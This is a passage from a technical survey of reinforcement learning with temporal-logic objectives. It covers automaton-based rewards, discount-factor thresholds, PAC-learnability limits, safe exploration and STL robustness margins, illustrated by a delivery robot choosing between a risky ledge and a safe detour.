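$$\big(\mathbf{FG}\,g_0\vee\mathbf{FG}\,g_1\big)\wedge\mathbf{G}\neg b,$$

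so the agent must settle in one of the two good cells and never enter the bad one. This is easy: go once, then rest forever.

The Rabin automaton has one pair for each good cell. The first pair's reward pays the agent for resting in the $g_0$ cell and pays nothing for resting in the $g_1$ cell. A learner that lands in the $g_1$ cell will therefore go again, which takes it to the bad cell with probability $p$ and back to the start with probability $1-p$. If $x$ is its chance of ending up in the $g_0$ cell, then

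$$x=p+(1-p)^2x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1}{2-p}.$$

The second pair gives $1/(1+p)$ by the same reasoning. With $p=0.5$, a learner that follows either reward succeeds two times in three, although there is a policy that never fails. Choosing a pair in advance commits the agent to one way of satisfying the formula before it knows which way chance will make possible.

Hahn and colleagues found a second fault that appears even with a single pair and no penalties. The formula is satisfied as long as accepting transitions keep occurring, but the reward also depends on how often they occur. For example, one policy may be certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps, while another has a 0.5 probability of taking one at every step and otherwise never takes any. The first is more likely to satisfy the formula, but it earns 0.1 per step on average and the second earns 0.5.

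### Limit-deterministic automata and a random ending

To fix this, Hahn and colleagues start with a Büchi automaton instead. It has only one accepting set, here of transitions rather than states, so there are no pairs to choose between. However, deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some LTL formulas, such as $\mathbf{FG}\,\mathit{up}$.

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton can express every LTL objective. Its states are divided into an initial part and a final part. The final part is deterministic, contains all the accepting transitions, and has no transitions back to the initial part. The only nondeterministic choice that matters is when to jump to the final part and which state to enter. In the product of the automaton and the Markov decision process, this jump becomes an extra action for the agent.

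In the four-cell grid, one jump leads to a final part that accepts as long as $g_0$ holds, and another to one that accepts as long as $g_1$ holds. The agent moves, sees where it has landed, stays there and takes the matching jump. It cannot undo a wrong jump, but it can choose better in the next run. In some automata, the right jump depends on events that have not happened yet. Hahn and colleagues use a type of automaton that avoids this problem in every MDP. Fewer automata still work when an opponent also makes moves.

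The second step replaces "infinitely often" with a target that the agent can reach. Hahn and colleagues add a state $t$ to the product and pick a number $\zeta$ between 0 and 1. Each accepting transition leads to $t$ with probability $1-\zeta$ and continues as before with probability $\zeta$. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching $t$ and nothing otherwise. A run that would take accepting transitions forever reaches $t$ with probability 1, because each of those transitions has the same chance of leading there, while a run that takes only a few will probably not reach it.

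Let $a$ be a policy's true satisfaction probability and $p_\zeta$ its chance of reaching $t$. Hahn and colleagues prove that

$$a\;\le\;p_\zeta\;\le\;a+(1-\zeta)f,$$

where $f$ is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into a set of states that it never leaves. The error comes from runs that reach $t$ by luck before they would have failed. It vanishes as $\zeta$ approaches 1. Since the product has finitely many policies that depend only on the current state, there is a smallest gap between the best of them and the next best. Once $(1-\zeta)f$ is below that gap for all of them, any policy that maximises the chance of reaching $t$ also maximises the satisfaction probability. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every $\zeta$ works.

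The effect appears in the endless delivery job $\varphi_{\text{again}}$, where each delivery is an accepting transition. The robot crosses the ledge successfully with probability $q=0.99^3$. If it always uses the ledge, it reaches $t$ with probability $q(1-\zeta)/(1-q\zeta)$.

| $\zeta$ | Chance of reaching the target, ledge | Chance of reaching the target, detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 1 |
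| 0.99 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 1 |
| True satisfaction probability | 0 | 1 |

The detour is better in every row, but the difference is much easier to detect from noisy estimates at 0.999 than at 0.9. Hahn and colleagues observed the same effect in a test model with two chains of states. The first chain was full of accepting transitions but led to a dead end, while the second had none along the way but ended well. With 20,000 training episodes and a low $\zeta$, Q-learning rated the two choices as equally good. It distinguished them only when $\zeta$ was close to 1, although in theory any value would have worked. Across 21 models, including the four-cell grid, a model checker with full access to the MDP confirmed the satisfaction probabilities the learner found.

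### Late rewards and discounts

A high $\zeta$ delays the reward. At 0.99, a robot on the detour makes 100 deliveries on average before it reaches the target $t$, which takes about 1,010 steps, and it receives no reward until then. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) brings the reward forward by giving a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not the run ends there. Each accepting transition ends the run with the same probability, $1-\zeta$, so the expected total reward is the probability of reaching $t$ divided by $1-\zeta$. All policies therefore rank in the same order under both rewards.

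The new reward can do without the target altogether. A run with $n$ accepting transitions then earns

$$1+\zeta+\zeta^2+\cdots+\zeta^{\,n-1},$$

which amounts to discounting only after a reward. A robot that takes ten steps between deliveries earns as much as one that takes three, so it has no reason to hurry.

However, leaving the other steps undiscounted creates a difficulty for Q-learning, because its convergence proof relies on discounting. Without discounting, the update rule may have several fixed points, some of them wrong. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if every estimate starts at 1, an undiscounted learner may never lower any of them. An agent going round in a useless loop would keep updating each estimate towards that of the next state, which is also 1.

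Their own reward uses two discount factors. In an accepting state the agent earns $1-\gamma_B$ and discounts everything later by $\gamma_B$. In any other state it earns nothing and discounts by $\gamma$. Both factors approach 1, but $\gamma$ has to do so much faster:

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B(\gamma)}=0.$$

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that each state's value then approaches its satisfaction probability, and that beyond some threshold below 1 the optimal policy for the reward is also optimal for the formula. Their experiments use $\gamma_B=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.99999$. With these settings, the ledge in the endless delivery job has a value of about 0.25 and the detour has a value of about 0.99.

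In the main case study, a robot has to go back and forth between its charger and a baby while avoiding a danger zone. If it bumps into the wall and wakes the baby, it has to fetch an adult before doing anything else. The automaton for this formula has 47 states and the product has 940. After 100,000 episodes, Q-learning had learned a policy that followed all the rules and took different routes depending on whether the baby was asleep. In another case study, with a simpler formula, the shortest route to a safe cell had a 0.2 chance of entering an unsafe one, and the learned policy took a longer route with no risk.

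Hasanbeig and colleagues developed another reward for limit-deterministic automata. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) describes a version for automata with several accepting sets, each of which a run must visit infinitely often. The method keeps a list of the sets the agent has not yet visited in the current round. It gives a fixed reward when the agent enters a set on the list, then removes that set. When the agent visits the last remaining set, the list starts again. With one set for A and another for B, a robot that has just been rewarded at B must return to A before it can be rewarded at B again.

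This gives frequent rewards, but the learner discounts them by a constant factor. Bozkurt and colleagues object that a learner using an earlier form of this reward might not find a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1, even when one exists. A single trip from A to B shows how a constant discount can cause this failure.

### How the discount chooses the route

With a reward of 1 on delivery and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot takes the ledge, but a higher factor changes its choice. In normal weather the ledge is worth $(0.99\gamma)^3$. On the detour, each of the ten stages takes one step plus any that gusts cancel, which gives

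$$\left(\frac{0.99\,\gamma}{1-0.01\,\gamma}\right)^{10}.$$

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Value of the ledge | Value of the detour | Route the learner takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 | Ledge |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.99 | Detour |

The weather, the formula and the reward are the same in both rows. With the smaller discount factor, discounting over the detour's seven extra steps lowers the expected return more than the 3 per cent risk of a fall does. The two routes have equal value at a discount factor of about 0.9958, so the designer has to choose a higher one to make the detour preferable.

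That threshold depends on the wind. If gusts came with probability 0.001 instead of 0.01, it would rise to about 0.9996. The discount factor has to be closer to 1 when the danger is rarer, and the designer of a model-free learner doesn't know how rare the danger is. The endless job has the same threshold because it repeats the same choice, but there a discount factor below the threshold leads to certain failure. Hasanbeig and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 in one of their experiments, a value that would lead the delivery robot to take the ledge.

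### Learning in a single run

Discounting also has a drawback for tasks that never end, because learners that use it usually train in episodes, with the agent returned to the start after each one. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, instead train the agent in one uninterrupted run to maximize its long-run average reward per step.

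They have to assume that the agent can get from every state of the environment to every other. They also have to restrict the formula to absolute liveness, which means that adding any finite history to the start of a satisfying run gives another satisfying run. $\mathbf{GF}\,\mathit{atA}\wedge\mathbf{GF}\,\mathit{atB}$ qualifies, but $\mathbf{G}\neg\mathit{fallen}$ does not, because a run that starts with a fall violates it whatever happens afterwards.

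Even then the automaton can trap the agent. For $\mathbf{FG}\,a\vee\mathbf{FG}\neg a$, an agent that has jumped to the part for $a$ can never reach the part for $\neg a$. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that resets the automaton to its first state without changing the environment. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and a penalty for each reset. If the penalty is large enough, resetting forever gives a negative average reward, so an optimal policy resets only finitely often. The history before the last reset is then finite, and if the rest of the run satisfies an absolute liveness formula, adding a finite history before it cannot make the formula false.

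In one of the counterexamples of Hahn and colleagues, average reward led the learner to choose a frequent but risky source of reward over a certain one. That can't happen here because, if the agent can reach any state from any other, the best probability of satisfying such a formula is either 0 or 1.

Kazemi et al. compared their method with those of Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. They tried 200 random settings for each method on each problem and trained for 10 million steps without restarts. On many problems, no setting of the older methods produced a policy that satisfied the formula, while on every problem some settings of the new method produced one that satisfied it with probability 1. When the older methods were allowed restarts, the results were mixed. On a small frozen lake, the new method learned in 1 second and the others took 20 and 10 seconds, but on a grid of 1,296 states, the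 new method took 16 seconds and the others took about 3.

The method cannot handle the ledge, because a robot on the ground can't get back up. It would suit the detour, where a shield that includes gusts in its abstraction confines the robot to 11 positions, and the robot can travel between any two of them. The shield would then enforce the safety part, and the average reward would cover the deliveries.

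### What finitely many steps can establish

All these results describe behavior in the limit. A designer wants to know how long to train before trusting the policy, and for most formulas no answer exists. Yang and colleagues asked for a learner that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), a standard requirement. Given an error $\epsilon$ and a failure rate $\delta$, the learner must return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within $\epsilon$ of the best. The number of steps it needs may depend on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

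They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. For example, "stay upright for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but $\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{atB}$ and $\mathbf{G}\neg\mathit{fallen}$ are not.

The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. In both, a robot is in a room with two buttons and has to get through a door. In the first environment, each press of the left button opens the door with probability $p$, and each press of the right button opens a trapdoor with probability $p$. In the second, the buttons are swapped. Nothing else happens in either environment. In both, the robot can get through the door with probability 1 by pressing the correct button until the door opens.

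Until the robot has seen a door or trapdoor open, it can only guess which building it is in. The chance of seeing neither in $N$ presses is $(1-p)^N$, and a guess is wrong half the time in at least one of the buildings. A PAC learner therefore needs

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

presses. For $\delta=0.1$ this is 16 when $p=0.1$, 1,609 when $p=0.001$ and about 1.6 million when $p$ is one in a million. No fixed number covers every $p$. To extend the argument to any formula that is not finitary, Yang and colleagues find a sequence of labels that a run can repeat as often as it likes without settling the formula, and use it in place of the waiting room. The same two buildings defeat the safety formula "never fall through the trapdoor".

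They also ran published algorithms, including those of Sadigh et al., Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al., while lowering $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply each time.

Designers can weaken the requirement by setting a deadline, which makes the formula finitary, or by accepting a learner that reports a bound on how far from optimal its policy might be, even if that bound is sometimes trivial. If they know a positive lower bound on every nonzero transition probability, then $p$ cannot be arbitrarily small and a guarantee becomes possible again.

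A fourth option replaces the formula with a similar objective. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that an objective is learnable if a program can calculate its value for any run to any desired accuracy. Such a program can read only finitely many steps before returning a value, so later events can change the value only slightly. The reward of Bozkurt and colleagues meets this condition when its two discount factors are held fixed.

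This guarantee applies only to the discounted objective. With $\gamma=0.99$, everything after the first 459 steps counts for less than 1 per cent, so a learner can be sure of finding a near-optimal policy after finitely many samples. On the single trip, that policy takes the ledge. To be sure that the guarantee carries over to the formula, the designer would need a discount factor above the threshold, which depends on the same unknown probabilities.

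### An opponent after training

The theorems in this line of work assume a single MDP with fixed probabilities and guarantee the best policy for that MDP. Even a learner with unlimited samples and an ideal reward can therefore fail completely against an adversary. For example, if the detour has the faulty lift, the learner takes the ledge, where a single gust can make it fail.

The lift is not needed if training took place in still air. Both routes then satisfy $\varphi_{\text{once}}$ with probability 1, so the formula does not distinguish between them. Any constant discount factor below 1 favours the shorter route, which is the ledge. The undiscounted reward of Hahn and colleagues leaves a tie, which their software breaks by choosing at random among the best actions. If the robot picks each route half the time, an adversary with one gust can make half its trips fail, although a policy that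 would have no failures under the same attack was equally good in training.

An adversary can also withhold its attacks during training, just as it can while a designer collects samples for a shield. It is in the same position as whoever sets $p$ in the example of the two buildings. A danger with a probability of one in a million per step has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 100,000 training steps, and an adversary can make sure that it doesn't appear. The rewards also depend on the labels being true, and an attacker may be able to forge them.

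A policy that satisfies a safety formula with probability exactly 1 in the training MDP will also satisfy it when an adversary picks each transition from those the MDP allows. As in the proof of minimum interference by Alshiekh and colleagues, any violation that the MDP allowed would have a positive probability, so there can be none. For example, a robot that learned to take the railed detour in gusty weather will stay upright however many gusts an adversary sends, as long as the gusts have only the effects they had in training.

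This protection resembles the protection from a shield with an exact abstraction, but it is more fragile. A probability of 0.9999 is not enough, because an adversary can pick the one run in ten thousand that fails. Yang and colleagues' theorem also means that no finite amount of training can confirm that the probability is exactly 1. The argument does not extend to liveness, because an adversary can keep the gusts on the detour blowing without pause.

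### Violations during training

None of these rewards prevents the robot from falling while it learns. That is acceptable in a simulator but expensive with a real robot.

Hasanbeig and colleagues reduce the number of such failures with what they call a safe padding, a set of actions that the agent currently considers safe enough to try. The agent needs some knowledge beforehand. It starts with a belief about how its own actions move it, which may be wrong, and it can see the labels of states within a certain radius. For each action it then estimates the risk of leaving the visible safe states within the next few steps:

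$$U_H(s,a)=1-\sum_{s'}P_a(s,a,s')\,u_0(s').$$

Here $P_a$ is the agent's current belief, and $u_0(s')$ is the chance that the agent stays among the safe states for $H$ steps from $s'$ if it makes the worst possible choices. The agent discards every action whose risk reaches a fixed limit. On its first visit to a state, it looks as far ahead as it can see and allows only the safest action. With more visits, it updates its belief from what it has observed, looks less far ahead and allows more actions. An ordinary Q-learner chooses among the remaining actions.

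In a 20-by-20 grid, the robot had to cross a bridge between unsafe areas, and 15 per cent of its moves took it to a random neighbouring cell. The padding reduced the share of training episodes that ended in an unsafe cell from 36 per cent to zero, and learning took 170 episodes instead of 500. In a PAC-MAN maze, where each ghost chased the player 90 per cent of the time, the padding reduced the share of failed episodes from 53 to 11 per cent.

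The grid result depends partly on the risk limit and viewing radius, which Hasanbeig and colleagues chose to suit this particular bridge. They advise more conservative values for an unknown environment. The PAC-MAN result, with far fewer violations but not zero, is a better guide to what to expect.

Against a persistent adversary, the padding has the same weakness as a shield built from samples. If the robot's initial belief contains no gusts, it estimates the risk on the ledge as 0 and can learn about gusts only by falling. Each calm step after that makes it more confident and shortens its lookahead, so an adversary who waits for the padding to grow will face a less careful robot than at the start.

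Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, separate safety from reward in a different way, which also works for robots with continuous states. For each automaton state, their method uses the transitions to extract the condition that keeps the automaton out of states from which it can no longer accept, and the list of subgoals that move the task forward. Both may change during the task, as when an area is off limits only until the robot has reached its first goal.

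The agent then trains two neural networks. One estimates the usual return, $Q^r$. The other estimates $Q^c$, the expected value of the lowest safety score over the rest of the run. The safety score is positive while the safety condition holds and negative when it fails. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest $Q^r$ among those with $Q^c>0$. Because rewards are rare, it also uses hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed attempts by treating a place the agent reached as if it had been the goal.

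Manganaris and colleagues compared this method with two earlier ones on three simulated robots. One, based on reward machines, ends the run at a violation. The other, the Logical Options Framework, learns a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for each unsafe step. The first task was to reach a goal without entering a forbidden area. The second was to go back and forth between two goals forever while avoiding the forbidden area. A 1,000-step run of the second task counted as a success if it contained at least one full loop and no violation.

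| Robot and task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical Options Framework | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, one goal | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| Quadcopter, one goal | 95% | 15% | 3% |
| Four-legged robot, one goal | 85% | 9% | 4% |
| Point mass, endless loop | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Quadcopter, endless loop | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot, endless loop | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Both new components raised the success rate. Without hindsight replay, the average success rate, excluding the loop task, fell from 92 to 13 per cent. When the second network predicted a discounted sum of violations instead of the lowest score, success on the tasks with safety conditions fell from 75 to 5 per cent. A policy trained in simulation also ran on a real robot arm, which reached three goals in turn inside a storage cabinet. The method covers only formulas that a deterministic Büchi automaton can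 express, so it cannot handle $\mathbf{FG}\,\mathit{up}$.

These results are much better than those from penalties or early endings, but the safety network gives no protection at the start because it must be trained on violations before it can predict them. Its limit also applies to an average. If the robot scores 1 while it is upright and −1 once it has fallen, the expected lowest score on one trip by the ledge in normal weather is $0.970-0.030=0.94$. This is well above 0, so the method permits the crossing. If an adversary causes a single gust, the lowest score on that trip is −1.

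## Rewards that measure the margin of safety

A robot that scores 1 for staying upright and −1 for falling gets the same score whether it passes 2 centimetres or 2 metres from the edge. Automaton rewards also ignore this difference. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) instead rewards the learner with a number that measures by how much a whole run satisfies or violates its formula.

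### Truncated LTL and the robustness degree

Li and colleagues write their formulas in truncated LTL, a version of LTL for runs that end. Its basic statements are inequalities $f(s)<c$ about the state $s$, such as "the distance to the goal is less than 0.2". It keeps LTL's usual operators and adds "then", which requires one event to happen at some point after another.

The robustness degree $\rho_t(\varphi)$ is the margin by which the run from step $t$ onwards satisfies $\varphi$:

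$$\begin{aligned}
\rho_t(f(s)<c)&=c-f(s_t), & \rho_t(\neg\varphi)&=-\rho_t(\varphi),\\
\rho_t(\varphi\wedge\psi)&=\min\big(\rho_t(\varphi),\rho_t(\psi)\big), & \rho_t(\mathbf{G}\varphi)&=\min_{t'\ge t}\rho_{t'}(\varphi),\\
\rho_t(\mathbf{F}\varphi)&=\max_{t'\ge t}\rho_{t'}(\varphi).
\end{aligned}$$

The value of a conjunction is the lower of its two parts' values. The value of "always" is the lowest value its subformula takes over time, and the value of "eventually" is the highest. A positive value at step 0 means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value means the run violates it.

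Suppose the delivery robot must always stay more than 0 metres from the edge and eventually come within 0.5 metres of B. One short run along the ledge gives these figures.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the edge | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Distance from B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 minus the distance from B | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

The "always" part has a margin of 0.2, the lowest figure in the first row. The "eventually" part has a margin of 0.4, the highest figure in the last row. The margin of the whole formula is the smaller of the two, 0.2.

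Until the run ends, the final margin can only be bounded. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses an interval that contains it. After step 1 in the example, the final margin cannot exceed 0.2, because a running minimum never increases.

Ending the run also changes what some formulas mean. On a finite run, $\mathbf{FG}\,p$ and $\mathbf{GF}\,p$ both hold exactly when $p$ holds at the last step. The endless delivery job $\varphi_{\text{again}}$ would therefore require the robot to be at both A and B at the last step. A designer who wants repeated deliveries in this setting has to give them deadlines.

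### An arm and a toaster

Li and colleagues first tested the margin as a reward on a simulated arm with three joints and noisy motion. In one task, the tip of the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the other, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order, without returning to any, while avoiding three obstacles. The learning algorithm ran a batch of trials and then shifted the policy towards the highest-scoring ones.

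Li and colleagues compared the margin with two hand-written rewards. One gave fixed amounts, such as 5 at the goal and −2 inside an obstacle. The other was a weighted sum of distances, with weights tuned by grid search. Averaged over four training runs, the margin gave the best results on both tasks. The weighted distances did nearly as well on the simpler task but much worse on the harder one, where the fixed amounts produced no useful policy. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the margin, because Li and colleagues used it to score all the policies, including those trained on the other two rewards.

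In the third test, a real two-armed Baxter robot learned to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required the robot to reach the slot, to keep its gripper closed until then and open afterwards, and never to hit the table or the toaster. Training took 80 updates of ten trials each, and each trial lasted about six seconds. The resulting policy succeeded in all ten test trials. When trained with a hand-tuned reward, the robot failed because it did not learn when to open its gripper.

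Ten successes are weak evidence of reliability, since the 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval for the success rate extends down to 0.69. Nobody pushed the arm during the trials. The reward did not prevent collisions during training, so Li and colleagues removed the toaster and let the arm pass through the space it had occupied, with a penalty that grew with the depth.

### Why a minimum is hard to learn from

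In the ledge run, the robot could move farther from the edge at step 2 or 3 without changing its reward, because only the worst step, step 1, counts. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) call this the shadowing problem in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*. A learner may improve 199 steps out of 200 and still get the same reward. If several steps tie for the worst, it has to improve all of them before the reward rises.

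Li and colleagues see the same property as an advantage, because it concentrates the learner's effort on the current bottleneck. This helps if the learner can find a change that relieves the bottleneck, but random exploration will often miss that change in a long run. The minimum also compares quantities in different units. Baxter's gripper position ran from 0 to 100, so Li and colleagues had to rescale it by hand to match the other margins. Without rescaling, the learner might work on one requirement and neglect the rest.

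A common remedy is to replace the minimum with a smooth approximation,

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\beta x_i},$$

which lies below the true minimum by at most $(\log n)/\beta$. The corresponding formula for a maximum lies above it by at most the same amount. For the four distances from the edge, $\beta=9$ gives about 0.155 instead of 0.2. A small improvement at step 1 now has 67 per cent of the effect it would have on the exact minimum, and one at step 2 has 27 per cent instead of none. At $\beta=50$, step 1 has 99 per cent and the shadowing is nearly back.

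Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used this approximation to steer a simulated car past an obstacle. With $\beta=9$, the car satisfied a one-goal formula after about 30 updates and a formula with three ordered goals after about 50. On the harder, three-goal task, their method learned faster and found a better policy than an algorithm that used the exact margin, but the two performed about equally well on the one-goal task.

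Smoothing makes the sign of the margin unreliable. The runs had 200 steps, so at $\beta=9$ the error in a single "eventually" operator can reach $(\log 200)/9$, about 0.59. A car that stayed 0.1 short of its goal throughout would score about 0.49, and this positive score would wrongly indicate that it had arrived.

Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no "and" operator can be smooth everywhere, have the right sign, and return $x$ when it combines $x$ with $x$. If one margin is 0 and the other is positive, the result must be 0 to have the right sign. So when both margins are 0, raising only one of them has no effect. Smoothness then implies that raising both by the same tiny amount has no effect to first order, but the result should rise by that amount because combining $x$ with $x$ must return $x$.

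Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* that even smoothed margins draw their learning signal from a few critical steps, and that the signal fades over long runs. They compute how each action affects the smoothed margin by differentiating through a simulator, and train a population of policies that share improvements while a repulsion term keeps them apart. They use the smoothed margin only for training and judge success by the exact one. Their method had the highest mean success rate on five of six drone and robot-arm tasks, and a real drone using a policy trained only in simulation returned a ping-pong ball to a target.

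### Deadlines and partial credit

Signal temporal logic (STL) attaches time limits to its operators and, like truncated LTL, uses inequalities and margins. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, studied formulas such as

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,12]}\big(\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,\mathit{atA}\wedge\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,\mathit{atB}\big),$$

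which requires, at every step from 0 to 12, a visit to A and a visit to B within the next two steps.

Q-learning needs a reward after each step that depends only on the current state, but this margin depends on recent history. Aksaray and colleagues therefore define a state as the last few positions. In a grid of 16 cells, remembering three positions gives 676 states. They also replace the outer minimum with a sum of per-step rewards. Each reward is $-e^{-\beta r}$, where $r$ is the margin of the inner formula over the remembered positions. For an outer "eventually", the reward is $e^{\beta r}$.

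After 2,000 training episodes each, the policy trained on the margin satisfied the formula in 93.6 per cent of test runs, compared with 73.2 per cent for the policy trained on satisfaction alone. In an earlier experiment of this kind, reported in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) found a success rate of 1 for training on the margin and 0 for training on satisfaction.

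Jones and colleagues explain that the learner rewarded only for success succeeded less often because it searches at random until it happens to succeed, while the margin gives "partial credit" to runs that nearly succeed. With unlimited training, the policy that maximises satisfaction probability would do at least as well on that measure as the policy that maximises the margin. The experiments therefore support the margin as an aid to learning, but not as a better definition of the goal.

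Storing positions becomes impractical when deadlines are long. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid it by first constructing a tube, a region that moves over time such that every path inside it satisfies the formula. If the tube has centre $c(t)$ and radius $R(t)$, the reward at each step is proportional to

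$$R(t)-\lVert x_t-c(t)\rVert,$$

the distance between the robot's position $x_t$ and the tube's wall, with a negative sign outside. The learner needs only its position and the time. But the tube commits it to one way of satisfying the formula, and because the learner adds up the rewards, it can make up for a moment outside with a longer stay near the centre.

### What "robust" can mean

The word "robust" can describe a single run with a large margin, a policy with a high satisfaction probability, or a policy with a high worst-case satisfaction probability. These properties do not imply one another.

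Take a steady policy whose runs all have a margin of 0.1, and an erratic one whose runs have a margin of 1 half the time and −0.5 the other half. The erratic policy has a mean margin of

$$0.5\times1+0.5\times(-0.5)=0.25,$$

so a learner that maximises the mean margin prefers it, although it violates the formula in half its runs.

| | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 0.1 | 0.25 |
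| Satisfaction probability | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case satisfaction probability, path shifted by up to 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case satisfaction probability, path shifted by up to 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last two rows assume that the adversary can shift the robot's path towards the danger but cannot influence which of the erratic policy's runs go well. The steady policy never fails without an adversary, but a shift of 0.2 makes it fail every time.

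Jones and colleagues prove that in some systems the policy with the best mean margin also has the best satisfaction probability. Their proof varies the probability of success while holding fixed how well successful runs do and how badly failed runs fail. The steady and erratic policies differ in both, so the proof does not apply to them.

The exponential rewards of Aksaray and colleagues also rank policies differently from the mean margin, although they treat the two as nearly equivalent. They used $\beta=50$, so for an "always" formula, a run with a margin of −0.5 incurs a penalty of at least $e^{25}$, and the learner avoids the erratic policy. For an "eventually" formula, a run with a margin of 1 receives a reward of at least $e^{50}$, and the learner prefers the erratic policy even more strongly than it would under the mean margin.

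In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) do not maximise the mean margin because it may favour policies that do very well on a few runs but often violate the formula. They translate the formula into an automaton with clocks and reward visits to its accepting states. The method uses the margin only in the inequalities, which it evaluates as if the measurements contained random noise. A policy that earns the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

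In tests on five simulated control tasks, including a version with a 30-step deadline, the method reached satisfaction rates at or near 1. Learners that received the margin as a reward and had access to past observations did much worse once the deadline applied. The noise in this method is random, so the results don't show how it would perform against an opponent who chooses the disturbance.

### One push or many

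Aksaray and colleagues describe a margin of $\varepsilon$ as an envelope around the run. If the inequalities measure distances, any run that stays less than $\varepsilon$ from the original also satisfies the formula. This condition applies to the total displacement at each moment, however many pushes caused it.

Suppose the robot follows a path with a margin of 0.2 metres, and each gust moves it 0.05 metres towards the edge instead of tipping it off. One gust leaves a margin of 0.15 metres, but if the robot does not correct its course, four gusts use up the whole margin and a fifth sends it over the edge.

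An adversary whose pushes add up to less than 0.2 metres over the whole run cannot cause a fall, however it times them. But if the limit is instead 0.05 metres per step, the pushes can add up to 10 metres over 200 steps, and no finite margin is enough for an endless run. To survive such an adversary, a policy needs feedback that corrects each push before the next ones add to it, and the margin of an undisturbed run does not measure how well the policy does that.

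### Training on the worst-case margin

A defender of margin rewards can reply that the learner should train with the adversary's pushes included. It would then maximise the lowest margin that any allowed adversary can cause, as in the worst-case training that *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes.

This is a good reply if the learner maximises the lowest margin over all runs rather than the mean. When the lowest margin is positive, every run satisfies the formula, so the worst-case satisfaction probability is 1. On the ledge, three uncorrected pushes of 0.05 metres would leave a margin of 0.05 metres, so the crossing would be safe. Three pushes of 0.07 metres would make it unsafe, and the learner would have to correct its course or take the detour.

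The minimum is hard to find because the worst adversary changes whenever the policy does. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* alternates between evaluating a policy under its optimal adversary and improving it against that adversary. In practice, the adversary is often a second learner. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) warns that this learner can learn faster than the agent, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. A learned adversary may also miss the most harmful attack, so a positive margin against it does not prove that the policy is safe.

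*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) uses less computation by estimating worst-case performance from the agent's ordinary training runs. The method achieved the highest worst-case returns in the benchmarks tested and trained faster than the other robust methods. But it only protects against false inputs to the agent, so it would not help a robot that the wind is pushing towards the edge.

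## Learning against an opponent in a stochastic game

A designer can use a stochastic game to compute a shield, but the game can also be the learning problem. The agent chooses the action in some states and the opponent chooses it in the others, and the transition probabilities are fixed but unknown. The games here are zero-sum, so the opponent's only aim is to make the formula fail.

For the delivery robot, each time step becomes two turns: the robot picks a move, then the opponent sees it and decides whether to send a gust. The robot looks for the policy with the highest worst-case probability of satisfying the objective, which is the right goal against a persistent adversary. Because the players take turns and both see the current state, the best achievable probability is the same whichever player commits to a policy first.

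### Minimax Q-learning

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games*, trace the standard algorithm to Littman, who extended Q-learning to games in 1994. After each turn, minimax Q-learning, or minimax-Q, updates its estimate by

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[R(s)+\gamma(s)\,V(s')\big],$$

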